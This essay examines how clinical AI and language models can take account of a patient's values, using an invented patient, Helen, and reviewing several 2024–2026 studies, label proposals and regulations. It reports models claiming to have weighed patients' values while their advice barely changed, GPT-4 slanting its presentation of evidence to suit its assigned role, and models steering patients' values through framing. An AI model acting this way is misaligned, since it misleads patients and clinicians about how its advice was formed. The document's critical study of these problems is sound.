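### Whether values make the advice opaque

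In his reply to McDougall, Di Nucci argues that systems like Watson are well placed to take account of patients' values. This fits awkwardly with his closing worry that doing so might make their advice opaque and "not purely medical", in which case doctors could not responsibly base a shared decision on it.

The second part of the worry is weak, since a recommendation based on survival alone isn't purely medical either. The first part is more serious. If a system calculated Helen's ranking from her swing weights, it could score B at 66 out of 100, C at 54 and A at 46. A doctor who saw only those scores could not tell whether B ranked first because it works better or because Helen dislikes side effects.

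The remedy is to show the medical estimates and the patient's priorities separately, much as the knee report did. Helen's doctor would first see each treatment's chances of survival and harm, which would be the same for any patient with her condition. Below them would be her answer in plain words, that she would give up 5 points of survival to avoid 10 points of lasting harm, followed by the resulting order of treatments. A last line could show what would change that order: A would come first if she minded the harm less than half as much, and C if she minded it nearly twice as much. A colleague who doubted the 64% survival figure for B could then challenge it without questioning Helen's priorities, and nobody would have to redo the estimates if she changed her mind.

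This works because the formula keeps the evidence separate from the patient's weights until the last step. Developers could instead train a machine learning model to produce a recommendation from patients' values, scans and test results together. Nobody could then tell how much of the advice came from the patient. Di Nucci's worry would be justified, even though this design is closer to the personalisation through big data that he hopes for.

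### Whether doctors would stop asking

Hatherley's doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue*, raises a different objection, that value-flexible systems could damage the conversation they are supposed to support. Finding out what a patient cares about takes thought and emotional effort, and a doctor with a list labelled as personalised may skip it. The doctor may also trust the system's account of the patient's values over her own. Patients could also wrongly conclude that the computer knows them better than they know themselves. Hatherley therefore thinks the remedy may be worse than the problem. He would rather have doctors tell patients which values the developers built in and withhold the recommendation until late in the consultation.

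Part of this objection concerns systems that predict patients' values instead of asking for them. Hatherley mentions proposals to infer preferences from social media, and points out that people's values change, so old posts may be a poor guide. The criticism is convincing, and a doctor who used such a prediction could also easily believe that the patient had been consulted when nobody had spoken to her.

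It applies less to a system that needs answers from the patient, because someone must still put the questions to Helen, and she can see her answers on the screen and correct them. But she could answer a questionnaire at home without talking to anyone, and a busy doctor might then see no need to discuss her priorities. The knee trials offer some reassurance. Patients who had answered preference questions beforehand reported at least as much shared decision-making as the others, and in the 2025 trial their appointments were no shorter. However, the aid in those trials gave no ranking, and a ranking would make it more tempting to end the discussion. As a simple precaution, the software could withhold the ranking until Helen and her doctor had gone through her answers together.

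In his later article on disclosure, Hatherley is less worried and says that such recommendations don't stop clinicians from discussing the options with patients. His alternative in the thesis also has a practical weakness. If a doctor tells Helen that the list assumes she cares only about survival, she has to reorder the treatments in her head, which software does better.

Conversation by itself does not always succeed either. The trials of open discussion reviewed by Witteman and colleagues did not have strong results, though they note that some researchers think an unhurried, high-quality talk with a health professional may suit some patients better than any exercise. In one trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, open discussion improved communication about future care but increased distress and did not reduce decisional conflict. In a more encouraging trial of 894 women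 with heavy periods, those who discussed their preferences were more satisfied and less likely to have the more invasive treatment.

### What numbers leave out

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can measure what matters to a person at all. Alice's case gives a reason for doubt. She wants to be there when her granddaughter is born, and no weight on five-year survival expresses that. Five-year survival is close to irrelevant to her goal if the birth is four months away.

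But the problem there is the choice of outcomes. A system could compare the treatments by Alice's chance of being alive and well enough to visit in four months, if someone asked her what mattered to her before choosing the outcomes. Few tools allow for this. Only 3 of the 50 studies in the ISPOR review let patients add their own items to the list, and another 2 let them choose from a set the designers had drawn up. If the list omits what a patient cares about most, so will her ranking, even though it looks personal.

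Other values don't work as weights. The formula assumes that enough extra survival can always make up for extra harm, but a violinist may refuse any treatment likely to numb her fingers, however much it improves her survival. A very large *w* would misrepresent her, because it would also imply that she strongly fears every other side effect. It works better to let her set a filter that excludes such treatments before the system ranks the rest, and to keep the excluded ones visible in case she reconsiders.

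Some patients will find it distasteful or impossible to say how many points of survival they would trade. They don't always have to, since in the example a single choice between A and B may be enough. If even that choice is too much, the doctor can leave out the ranking and talk through the outcomes, because a number the patient doesn't recognise as her own is no better than one the developer chose.

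## How language models respond to a patient's stated values

A patient who can't say how many points of survival she would trade may still say that quality of life matters more to her than length. The formula can't use that statement, but a language model can take it along with her medical details and recommend a treatment. This looks like the easiest way to build the value-flexible system McDougall wanted, since it needs no questionnaire or weights. It is still unclear whether her statement changes the recommendation, and whether it does so by the right amount.

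### A small experiment with four models

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, took two cases from the notes of staff who coordinate care for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for those on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu tested four models on 13 versions of each case, for 104 trials in total. One version stated no preference, and the other 12 each ended with a different sentence in which the patient stated one.

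The 12 sentences came in opposing pairs. In one pair, the patient either put quality of life ahead of length of life or wanted to live as long as possible despite side effects. The other pairs concerned risk, cost, natural remedies, the burden of treatment and how much say the patient wanted. Each model recommended a treatment and scored its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu had decided in advance which way the score should move for eight of the sentences.

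| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average shift, in points | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |

The largest possible shift on this scale is 4 points, so the average shifts are about 13% to 27% of the maximum. Basu's text gives 3% to 7%, the result you get if you divide the averages by four twice.

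Every model marked the patient's values as acknowledged in every usable answer. Basu interprets the contrast between this and the modest shifts as a form of misalignment. But the acknowledgement is weak evidence that the models used those values, because the instructions told them to take stated preferences into account and the answer form included a yes-or-no field for whether they had.

It is also hard to say how large the shifts should have been. A model that starts at 3 can move only 2 points in either direction, so DeepSeek-R1 used more than half the room it had. Claude and Gemini started at 2. Both moved up 2 points for the patient who wanted to live as long as possible, but Claude moved only half a point for the patient who put quality of life first, and Gemini did not move at all. Their default advice may already have been gentle enough for her. The same treatment can also be best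 for patients with quite different values, as B would be for many patients in the invented example. A stricter test would give the model the figures for A, B and C, describe a patient whose values imply a known first choice, and check whether the model chose that treatment.

Basu also tried six changes to the instructions, using GPT-5.2 and the patient with chest discomfort. One change told the model to list the patient's values and explain how each had affected its decision before it recommended anything. The model's total shift across the 12 sentences fell from 8 points to 7, although this seems the obvious remedy. Making the model score each option against several criteria raised the total to 11 points, and so did making it report its own default leanings first. Both also raised the number of shifts in the expected direction from four to five out of eight. None of the six changes had a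 statistically significant effect. One could hardly have had any effect, because it added a second step that criticised the recommendation but never fed the criticism back to revise it.

Because each sentence was run only once, a one-point drop doesn't show that listing values does harm, but there is no sign that it helps. The experiment as a whole shows that a model's output can include a statement that the patient's values were considered while the scores for its advice barely change. Two cases are too few to rank the four models, and no clinician checked whether the recommended treatments had changed along with the scores. Basu calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one with 20 to 30 cases and a panel of clinicians.

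### Larger studies and newer models

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, came closer to the stricter test. Using 1,248 versions of emergency cases, they first asked each model how likely the patient was to need emergency care, then asked in a separate query whether to send the patient to hospital. From the two sets of answers, they calculated how many times more heavily each model's decisions weighted a missed emergency than an unnecessary referral.

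The researchers then told the models what that ratio should be. Under the cut-off formula, a ratio of 5 means referring anyone whose chance of needing emergency care is above about 17%, and a ratio of 10 lowers the cut-off to about 9%. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini hardly adjusted when run with minimal reasoning.

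Without instructions, the models' ratios varied widely and changed with the amount of reasoning the researchers allowed. Yet all the models were very good at identifying which patients were more likely to need emergency care. Two models could therefore assess a patient's condition the same way and still give different advice.

A capable model can follow a value judgement stated as a number. A patient's sentence is vaguer, so the model has to decide how much weight it implies. None of these studies directly compared the two, so it is uncertain how much of the difference between Basu's results and these results comes from the wording rather than the newer models or the simpler decision.

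For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, and two physicians approved each one. Every dilemma stated what the patient or family wanted and offered two defensible options, such as keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or letting them leave. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each one once.

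The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. In 82% of the dilemmas, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten when asked repeatedly, so a patient who asked it for a second opinion would usually get the same answer. Its explanations still usually discussed values on both sides.

For three of the models, Chandak and colleagues also reversed the phrases that expressed values, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. The models departed from their usual answer 23% of the time, compared with 3% when given the original text again. Rewording the phrases without changing their meaning had much less effect, so the models were responding to the values expressed in the text. An unchanged answer does not show that a model ignored the patient, because some of the phrases concerned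 harm or fairness, and the rest of a case could favour the same option either way.

The researchers also used the pattern of choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to four principles: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. The physicians as a group gave 44% of the weight to the patient's wishes. Eight of the models were within the range of individual physicians overall, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro were outside it and gave the patient's wishes only 6% to 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested in July 2026, gave the patient's wishes 12%, about twice as much as GPT-5.2.

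These percentages are rough. Physicians who relabelled the dilemmas agreed only 59% of the time on which principles an option served, and the 25 on the panel were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals. Some dilemmas also involved patients in danger, whose wishes a doctor might reasonably override. There is no good reason, however, to override Helen's choice between A, B and C. But a model that gives patients' wishes little weight when they conflict with its view of their interests could well give hers little weight too, and it would probably still mention them in its explanation.

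### Asking the same model in different roles

Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, trace a language model's defaults partly to its training. The model first learns from huge amounts of text, and then people write example answers for it and rank the answers it produces. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, only about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. Their judgements helped to shape the model's answers, though they were not chosen for their views on survival and side effects.

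A user's instructions can then change the model's position on treatment. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short, but not abnormally so, with a borderline growth hormone level. In the role of his specialist, GPT-4 wrote to the insurance company to argue for hormone treatment. As the insurance company, it refused to pay, and as his parents, it wrote him a kind letter advising against treatment.

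Part of this demonstration proves little, because the specialist was instructed to seek approval and the parents to discourage their son. But the insurer was instructed only to reply, so the refusal came from GPT-4.

The letters also differ in how they present the evidence. An X-ray showed that the boy's "bone age", a measure of how mature the skeleton is, was 15. This was presented as a sign that time for treatment was running out in the specialist's letter, but as a sign of normal growth in the insurer's. A model that knows what someone wants may therefore adjust its account of the facts as well as its conclusion. If Helen told a model that she dreaded side effects, it might describe treatment A's survival advantage less favourably than it would to someone else, and she would have no way of noticing.

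That is a good reason to keep the estimates separate from the values, as the formula does. A developer could ask the model for each treatment's chances of survival and harm before telling it anything about Helen's wishes, much as Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities in a separate query. The model could then explain the outcomes to her in plain language and help her answer a question about trade-offs. The formula would rank the treatments, giving her answer exactly the weight she chose.

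### Labels for a model's values

Hospitals that only ask a model for its recommendation need another way to find out which values its recommendations favour. One proposal is the "Values In the Model" label from the RAISE (Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare) symposium. Goldberg, Balicer, Bhat and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* names Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School as the leader of the work.

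In one example from *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a 60-year-old man has lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each test recommends a scan, while one adjusted by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the patient would have no reason to suspect that money had influenced it.

In the second example, a young woman is in hospital with heart complications from anorexia and refuses supplements. Clinicians split over whether to feed her by tube against her will, with 53% prioritizing preventing harm and 47% her autonomy. Fourteen language models also disagreed with one another.

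For one part of the label, the developer would have to disclose, for instance, whether training had pushed the system towards recommending more procedures. Tests with cases like these would supply the other part, which could show whether the system tends to recommend aggressive treatment and whether it puts autonomy or preventing harm first. The label would also separate values about money and resources from those about the individual patient's care.

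Basu designed the experiment partly to supply data for these labels, and the results show that the labels would need separate figures for different cases. GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 for the patient with chest discomfort and 3 for the patient with cancer, so a single figure would not have described both. Labels would also go out of date, since the usual recommendation changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 of the 50 dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used. The test cases also need replacing from time to time, because published ones may appear in new models' training data.

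A label that gives only a model's default advice would be of limited use to Helen's doctor, who intends to tell the model what Helen wants. The label would be more useful if it also showed how far the advice changes when a patient states her values, and whether it changes in the right direction. A hospital might sensibly choose a model with an aggressive default that responds well to patients' values over one with a moderate default that barely responds to them.

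### Predicting what a patient would want

Other systems would predict the patient's values without asking, an idea researchers developed for patients who cannot answer. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), Annette Rid and David Wendler first formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about the treatment they would want in various situations and about characteristics such as their age, sex and religion. A statistical model could then use an unconscious patient's characteristics to estimate what they would probably choose.

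Critics objected that the patient preference predictor treats the patient as a member of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions, preferably with permission given in advance. When they wrote, they knew of no one who had built or tested such a system.

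One example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Survey data might suggest that most women like her would not, but a personalized prediction based on her own writing might be that she would.

There is a strong case for using a predictor here. In the studies that Earp and colleagues cite, relatives did only slightly better than chance at identifying what the patient would want when it was unclear which treatment was medically best. Many relatives also find the responsibility of deciding very distressing. A predictor would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than relatives, and the family could treat its prediction as one more source of information.

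Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalizing a patient preference predictor doesn't make it useful. If a patient once wrote about tube feeding, her family can read what she wrote, in context, and doesn't need a model to imitate her. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model's answer will still sound like her, but it will be a guess based on what other people want.

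This objection is serious, but it seems to leave out the patients in between, whose views are scattered over years of messages that no relative could read in a week. Software could help by finding the relevant passages and showing them to the family, which would be safer than having it speak in S's voice. Earp and colleagues themselves warn that language models sound equally confident whether or not they have good evidence. Nobody can check the answer afterwards, because only S could confirm it.

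Almost none of this supports predicting the values of a patient who can speak. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) states the usual rule that doctors should be guided by the wishes of an adult who has capacity. For S, the alternative to a predictor is asking relatives, whose predictions are little better than chance, whereas doctors can ask Helen herself.

If Helen forms her view of lasting side effects only when she hears what they are like, her old emails can't contain it. If her doctor then read her a prediction, she might adopt it as her own view, particularly if she believed the computer had studied her carefully. Some patients would also object to the method itself. Earp and colleagues accept that people can have preferences about how others find out what they want, and recommend that the use of a predictor be voluntary wherever possible.

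The software could avoid most of these problems by using a prediction only to help choose its questions. If people like Helen usually have a *w* between 0.1 and 0.5, it could start by asking about A and B, where her answer is likely to matter, and leave C for later. Her own answer would still determine the ranking.

### Steering values while they form

Asking patients about their values carries its own risks when a language model does it, but Allen, Levy and Wilkinson broadly favour such conversations in *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (*Bioethics*, 2025). They argue that people rarely make important decisions alone. Someone buying a house consults websites, relatives and a lawyer, and a patient deserves similar support, which they call scaffolding. A language model could answer questions at any hour, including ones patients feel are too trivial for a doctor, and help patients make a general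 value precise enough to guide a choice.

In one proposal, the patient first discusses goals and values with the doctor. The patient then talks to the model at home for as long as they like, and the model writes a report of their questions, worries and apparent misunderstandings. The doctor reads the report, discusses whatever remains unclear with the patient and confirms their consent.

But Allen and colleagues also warn that a model might steer patients "toward certain value hierarchies", or settle a question before the patient has finished thinking about it. Even the order and wording of its questions could suggest how much length of life is worth compared with quality of life. For example, a model could describe Helen's choice between A and B as whether to accept "a slightly lower chance of survival" to avoid serious permanent harm, or as whether to accept a higher chance of her cancer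 coming back to avoid some side effects. The two descriptions are equally accurate, but she might respond to them differently.

Formative autonomy is at stake here. Allen and colleagues use the term for the autonomy people exercise when they settle their own values while making a choice. If the model's questions about what matters to Helen produced her answer, its recommendation reflects the model's values. This is easy to miss because the recommendation fits her answer perfectly.

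Doctors do this too, but Allen and colleagues point out that researchers can examine a model's questions systematically, which is rarely possible with a doctor's. They suggest that a model should offer several ways of weighing the values in conflict, ask patients for their own reasons, and remind them that it is there for support and has no authority over the decision. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (2026) adds that hospitals should tell patients when AI shapes how they receive information, and should make someone responsible if the framing contributes to a bad decision.

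The steering would be hard to detect. If patients who had used a model chose differently from those who hadn't, the reason might only be that the first group understood their options better. Allen and colleagues therefore propose several measures, including whether the choice matches the patient's values, whether it stays the same when the patient reconsiders and whether the patient can explain it. The first measure, called value congruence, can't detect this kind of steering.

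A more direct check would be to randomly assign patients to models that present questions about the same trade-off in different words or in a different order, and compare the resulting weights. If the average *w* were 0.2 with one version and 0.6 with another, the difference in wording or order would be enough to change a typical patient's first choice from A to B.

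## Four orders for a consultation that uses a recommending system

A doctor who uses a recommending system can ask about the patient's values before the software runs, while they discuss the options, or after they have read the ranking together. The patient may also arrive with her own recommendation. Helen has to choose between A, B and C from the invented example. She gives lasting harm half the weight of survival, so B suits her best in all four orders.

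| Order | Her doctor sees the ranking | Helen sees the ranking | Her values come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking first | Before the appointment | At the start | At the end |
| Values first | After Helen has answered | At the same time as her doctor | Before the system ranks anything |
| Ranking held back | When they are ready to decide, or earlier in private | When they are ready to decide | While they discuss the options |
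| Chatbot first | When Helen shows it to him | At home | Whenever somebody asks |

Nobody appears to have compared how long a consultation takes under each order, and research on related tools gives only a rough idea.

### Ranking first

Helen's doctor opens with a list that ranks treatments by survival, in the order A, B, C. He explains the figures and at the end asks what matters to her.

If the clinic is running late, that last question is the easiest part of the appointment to drop. He may already have said "so we'll go ahead with A", and Helen would have to reopen a decision he seems to consider settled. By her own standards, A would leave her 6.5 points worse off. If the software had filtered out B, even a long talk about her values might not lead them to consider it again.

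This order needs no preparation, so it is probably the quickest. The doctor can also repair most of the damage with little effort. He can tell Helen that the software sorted the treatments only by survival, then ask whether she would give up 6 points of survival to avoid 25 points of lasting harm. If he asks before she picks a treatment and is willing to drop the list after hearing her answer, he is still treating her as an equal partner.

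### Values first

This time the doctor asks Helen about her values before he runs the software. She can't state a trade-off until she knows what the treatments might do to her, so he first describes the possible outcomes without mentioning any recommendation. She prefers B's figures to A's, and her answers give a *w* of about 0.5. The system ranks the treatments B, C, A, and she and the doctor look at the list together.

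If he had asked too early, she might have given a *w* of 1, and C would have come first on the list. Such a mistake could be harder to correct than one in ordinary conversation, because the list is presented as reflecting her own priorities and she sees it late in the consultation, when advice seems to be especially persuasive. The doctor should therefore read her answer back to her before he opens the list, and run the software again if she changes her mind.

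The extra time may be mostly the patient's. In the study by van Lent and colleagues, patients prepared at home with an online tool, and their consultations were barely longer. But neither that tool nor the one in the knee trials ranked treatments, and reviewing a ranking would add a few minutes.

This order gives Helen the most influence over the list, but her doctor can still fail her by treating the printout as a substitute for talking to her.

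### Holding the ranking back

In the third order, the doctor keeps the ranking out of the conversation until he and Helen are ready to decide. This lets them talk first, which matters if Hatherley is right that recommending systems will damage trust, empathy and communication. In *Data over dialogue*, he argues against Eric Topol, a prominent advocate of AI in medicine, who predicts that such systems will give doctors more time for patients and restore "the human touch".

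Helen and her doctor discuss the three treatments, and she says she is leaning towards B. Then he opens the system's list, which ranks treatments by survival and puts A first. She may wonder whether she has misunderstood something, and she may switch, as many of the German patients did when late advice contradicted their choice. The doctor can reduce this risk by explaining how the system ranks treatments before he shows her the result. Having the system rank them by her answers would be better still.

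A doctor can delay the system's output without hiding it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of US adults surveyed said it was extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about using AI in their care. Helen's doctor could say at the start that he will consult a system later and would like to hear from her first.

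Holding back all of the software's output could also make care worse. The software may list a treatment that the doctor forgot, and in the trial of American doctors with GPT-4, those who saw its assessment first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. A sensible compromise is to show the full list of options and the outcome estimates early and delay only the ranking.

When the ranking agrees with what Helen and her doctor have already worked out, this order adds very little time. When it disagrees, they find out at the end of the appointment and may need another one. They talk most equally if neither has seen the ranking. If he has looked at it in private, he may steer her towards A without either of them noticing.

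### When the patient has already asked a chatbot

Many patients now have a recommendation before the doctor does. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026, in which 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons and 22% used them for information about treatments. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) puts use in the past year at 32%. Gallup found 25% in late 2025. Among the recent users it surveyed, 59% had turned to AI before a visit and 56% after one, according to Physicians Practice's *7 ways to handle the patient who brought AI to the visit* (2026).

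It is harder to say how many patients with a decision like Helen's do this. Only 17% of people aged 65 or over in the Pew survey used chatbots for health, compared with 44% of those under 30, and cancer mostly affects older people. Yet oncologists have the impression that about half of their patients use AI for information, according to EMARKETER's *Oncologists report about half of cancer patients are using AI for information*.

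Suppose Helen typed her diagnosis into a chatbot, asked for the best treatment and got A. Her doctor doesn't know what she told the chatbot, and neither of them knows how it weighed survival against harm. The doctor usually proposes a treatment first, but here Helen brings the first proposal, which may not reflect her values any better than a hospital's list would.

Some doctors find it irritating when patients check their advice against AI. Jason Goldman, a Florida internist quoted in *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* (Becker's Hospital Review), said that patients had used chatbot conversations to justify stopping lifesaving cholesterol medication. When patients want to check his recommendation with AI, he thinks, "Then why are you here?" He has good reason to worry about the medication, but a patient who checks one source of advice against another is doing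 what shared decision-making encourages.

Most patients don't seem to treat an AI's answer as final. Only 4% of those who use AI for health information told Gallup they strongly trust its accuracy. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a small online survey in which 30 of 63 chatbot users had followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. But only 12 had cross-checked it.

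Other patients use AI instead of seeing a doctor. Gallup estimates that about 14 million American adults have skipped a visit after using AI. Pharmacy Business reports that 15% of respondents in a March 2026 British survey had consulted a chatbot instead of making an appointment with a general practitioner.

If Helen does come, Di Palma and colleagues advise her doctor to treat the chatbot's answer as part of her history. He should ask what she typed, read the full answer and find out whether she has already acted on it. Then he should ask what she found convincing or worrying. He can keep whatever is correct, point out specific mistakes and add what the chatbot didn't know.

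What she typed may also be her first statement of her values. If she asked for "the best chance", her doctor can ask whether she meant the best chance of avoiding a recurrence or of getting back to her normal life.

Asking the chatbot to check itself is a poor substitute for this. Di Palma and colleagues cite a test in which ten language models were asked "Are you sure?" without being given new clinical information. The models changed more diagnoses from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct.

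The effect on time is uncertain. In the survey that EMARKETER reported, 11% of oncologists said that AI increased the time they spent clearing up patients' confusion, and only 10% thought it helped patients understand their options or know what to ask. But 46% of the recent AI users Gallup surveyed said that AI had made them more confident about asking a provider questions. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that among Americans in general, 47% expect AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, and 10% expect it to improve them.

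The doctor can still be an equal partner here, provided that he takes Helen's research seriously and says plainly where it is wrong.

### Where three proposals put the patient's values

Three published proposals offer clinicians a procedure for consultations that involve AI. Macri and Roberts provide a guide, *AI-Supported Shared Decision-Making (AI-SDM)* (As'ad, Faran and Joharji, 2025) illustrates its framework with a stroke example, and Di Palma and colleagues propose a relational framework.

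| Proposal | Where values come in | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Macri and Roberts (2023) | Third of five parts, before the options | Values collected from earlier studies, but no test of the guide |
| As'ad and colleagues (2025) | First of four phases, before the software produces its advice | One invented case |
| Di Palma and colleagues (2026) | During the discussion, at no fixed point relative to the ranking | 21 selected sources, coded by one author |

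In the guide by Macri and Roberts, using AI is one of the options that clinician and patient review in the fourth part, so Helen could turn it down before any system had ranked her treatments. However, the values that the guide lists are mostly about AI, such as trust, privacy, safety and fairness. If Helen's doctor learned that she worries about her medical data, he would know more about whether to use the system, but not about whether A or B should come first. He would have to learn that from the more general talk about what matters to her, which the guide also encourages.

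As'ad and colleagues' framework comes closest to the values-first order. The patient states goals and attitudes to risk, the clinician adds the medical history, and the software supplies predictions and guidelines. The software then combines these into a report for the clinician and a simpler explanation for the patient. Both can question the result and compare the original and updated versions side by side. The software offers several options with evidence instead of a single instruction.

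In one example, an 82-year-old with a blocked artery in the brain could have a procedure to remove the clot or rely on medication. The procedure might raise the chance of living independently from 25% to 50%, with a 10% risk of bleeding in the brain. The patient and family want to maximise independence, and the patient chooses the procedure.

This is an easy test because the patient's main goal is the outcome that the procedure improves. A patient who feared surviving with severe disability more than dying would be a harder test. This patient also has mild cognitive impairment and needs treatment urgently, so the family might supply most of the values.

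The framework also has two features that could reintroduce hidden value judgements. When a prediction conflicts with a guideline, the software automatically gives more weight to "validated risk factors" and flags only what remains unresolved. Someone has to choose that weighting, and it may not match the patient's own. The software can rearrange a comparison to emphasise non-surgical treatments for a patient who is worried about surgery. This could give a nervous patient a one-sided account of the facts, although As'ad and colleagues present it as personalisation.

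Di Palma and colleagues care less about the order of steps than about whether the patient's stated priorities changed the discussion. They insist that those priorities come from the patient if she can take part. A predicted preference may prompt a question but should not settle the decision. By this test, ranking first is acceptable if Helen's answer moves her doctor from A to B, and values first is unacceptable if he records her answer and then forgets it. The test seems right for Helen, but a good consultation with a patient who cared only about survival would fail it. She would agree with a list ranked by survival, so her answer would change nothing.

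They also want studies of AI-assisted decisions to report when patients saw the system's output and how clinicians asked for their preferences. This requirement would be among the most useful for researchers comparing the four orders.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

In any of these orders, Helen's doctor may prefer B while the software ranks A first. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) uses an invented case to examine this kind of disagreement. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding in the gut has a small blood clot in the lung. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding.

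Ethicists have suggested that doctors should defer to the system, overrule it or ask a second doctor. Pozzi and colleagues accept that each can sometimes be right but object to all three as general rules. The system may lack information that Dr Parker gained by looking at and listening to the patient. Overruling it can waste a useful warning, and guidelines that require doctors to have this power tend not to specify when they should use it. Asking a second doctor takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and that doctor might recommend a third treatment.

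Pozzi and colleagues would first find out whether the disagreement is about the evidence, how much weight it deserves, or values. They reject a standard protocol because the right response depends on the source of the disagreement.

If Helen's doctor has seen a scan that the software lacked, their disagreement is about evidence, and someone should update the estimates. If he doubts that A's 6-point advantage in the trials applies to a woman of Helen's age, the disagreement is about how much weight the trials deserve. But if he accepts every figure and still puts B first, he and the software are using different values of *w*. He should then ask Helen for hers, because neither his nor the developer's should settle the matter.

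Pozzi and colleagues also see merit in compromise. Dr Parker, for instance, might take the system's advice into account and prescribe a short course of blood thinners. This can be sensible when the doctor and the system each have part of the evidence. It works less well for values, because a compromise between the doctor's priorities and the developer's may not be close to the patient's. If the software favoured A and the doctor favoured C, B would look like a fair compromise. It would suit Helen, but a patient with a *w* of 0.1 would be better off with A.

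Agreement can also mislead. Pozzi and colleagues cite research on "false confirmation", in which a clinician and a system are both wrong and the clinician becomes more confident because they agree. Something similar can happen with values. A doctor who cares mainly about survival would find that the list matched his priorities, and might see no reason to ask Helen anything.

### What the rules say about order

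Rules for these systems cover the form of the output and the clinician's power to reject it, but give much less guidance on when to ask patients about their values.

The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software is mainly about the form of the output, and it treats lists and rankings more leniently than single recommendations. It makes an exception for single recommendations when only one option is clinically appropriate. A, B and C are all reasonable for Helen, so software that showed her doctor only B would not qualify for the exception, even if it had calculated B from her own answers. A list that ranked the treatments with *w* at zero could still be exempt from device regulation. The professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendations, but a system can meet that condition even if nobody has asked about the patient's values.

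The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight on high-risk systems. Di Palma and colleagues point out that health software is not automatically high-risk, since its classification depends on its intended purpose. Article 14, which Pozzi and colleagues quote, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can "disregard, override or reverse" its output. This clause does not set the order of the consultation, so a doctor who shows Helen the list first and one who holds it back would both comply if they were free to reject A.

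The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health also asks that clinicians be able to override a system's decisions, to protect human autonomy. This requirement doesn't mention order either, and it gives the power to the clinician. The American Medical Association's 2024 principles come a little closer by calling for a qualified person to intervene at specified points during the decision. A hospital could make a conversation about values one of those points, but the principle does not require it.

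Italy's 2025 law on AI gives patients a right to information about the use of AI in their care and leaves the decision with health professionals. Di Palma and colleagues read it together with the country's 2017 law on consent, which counts time spent communicating as part of care. On their reading, Helen's doctor should explain what the ranking contributed to his advice, and a general notice that the hospital uses AI would not be enough. He should do this whether she sees the ranking at the beginning or at the end.

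The ordinary duties of consent give the clearest rule on order. In the United Kingdom, doctors must find out what matters to a patient and tell her about the reasonable alternatives before she decides. A doctor would breach these duties by booking treatment A before asking Helen about side effects, but not by opening the appointment with a ranked list and then asking her before she chose.
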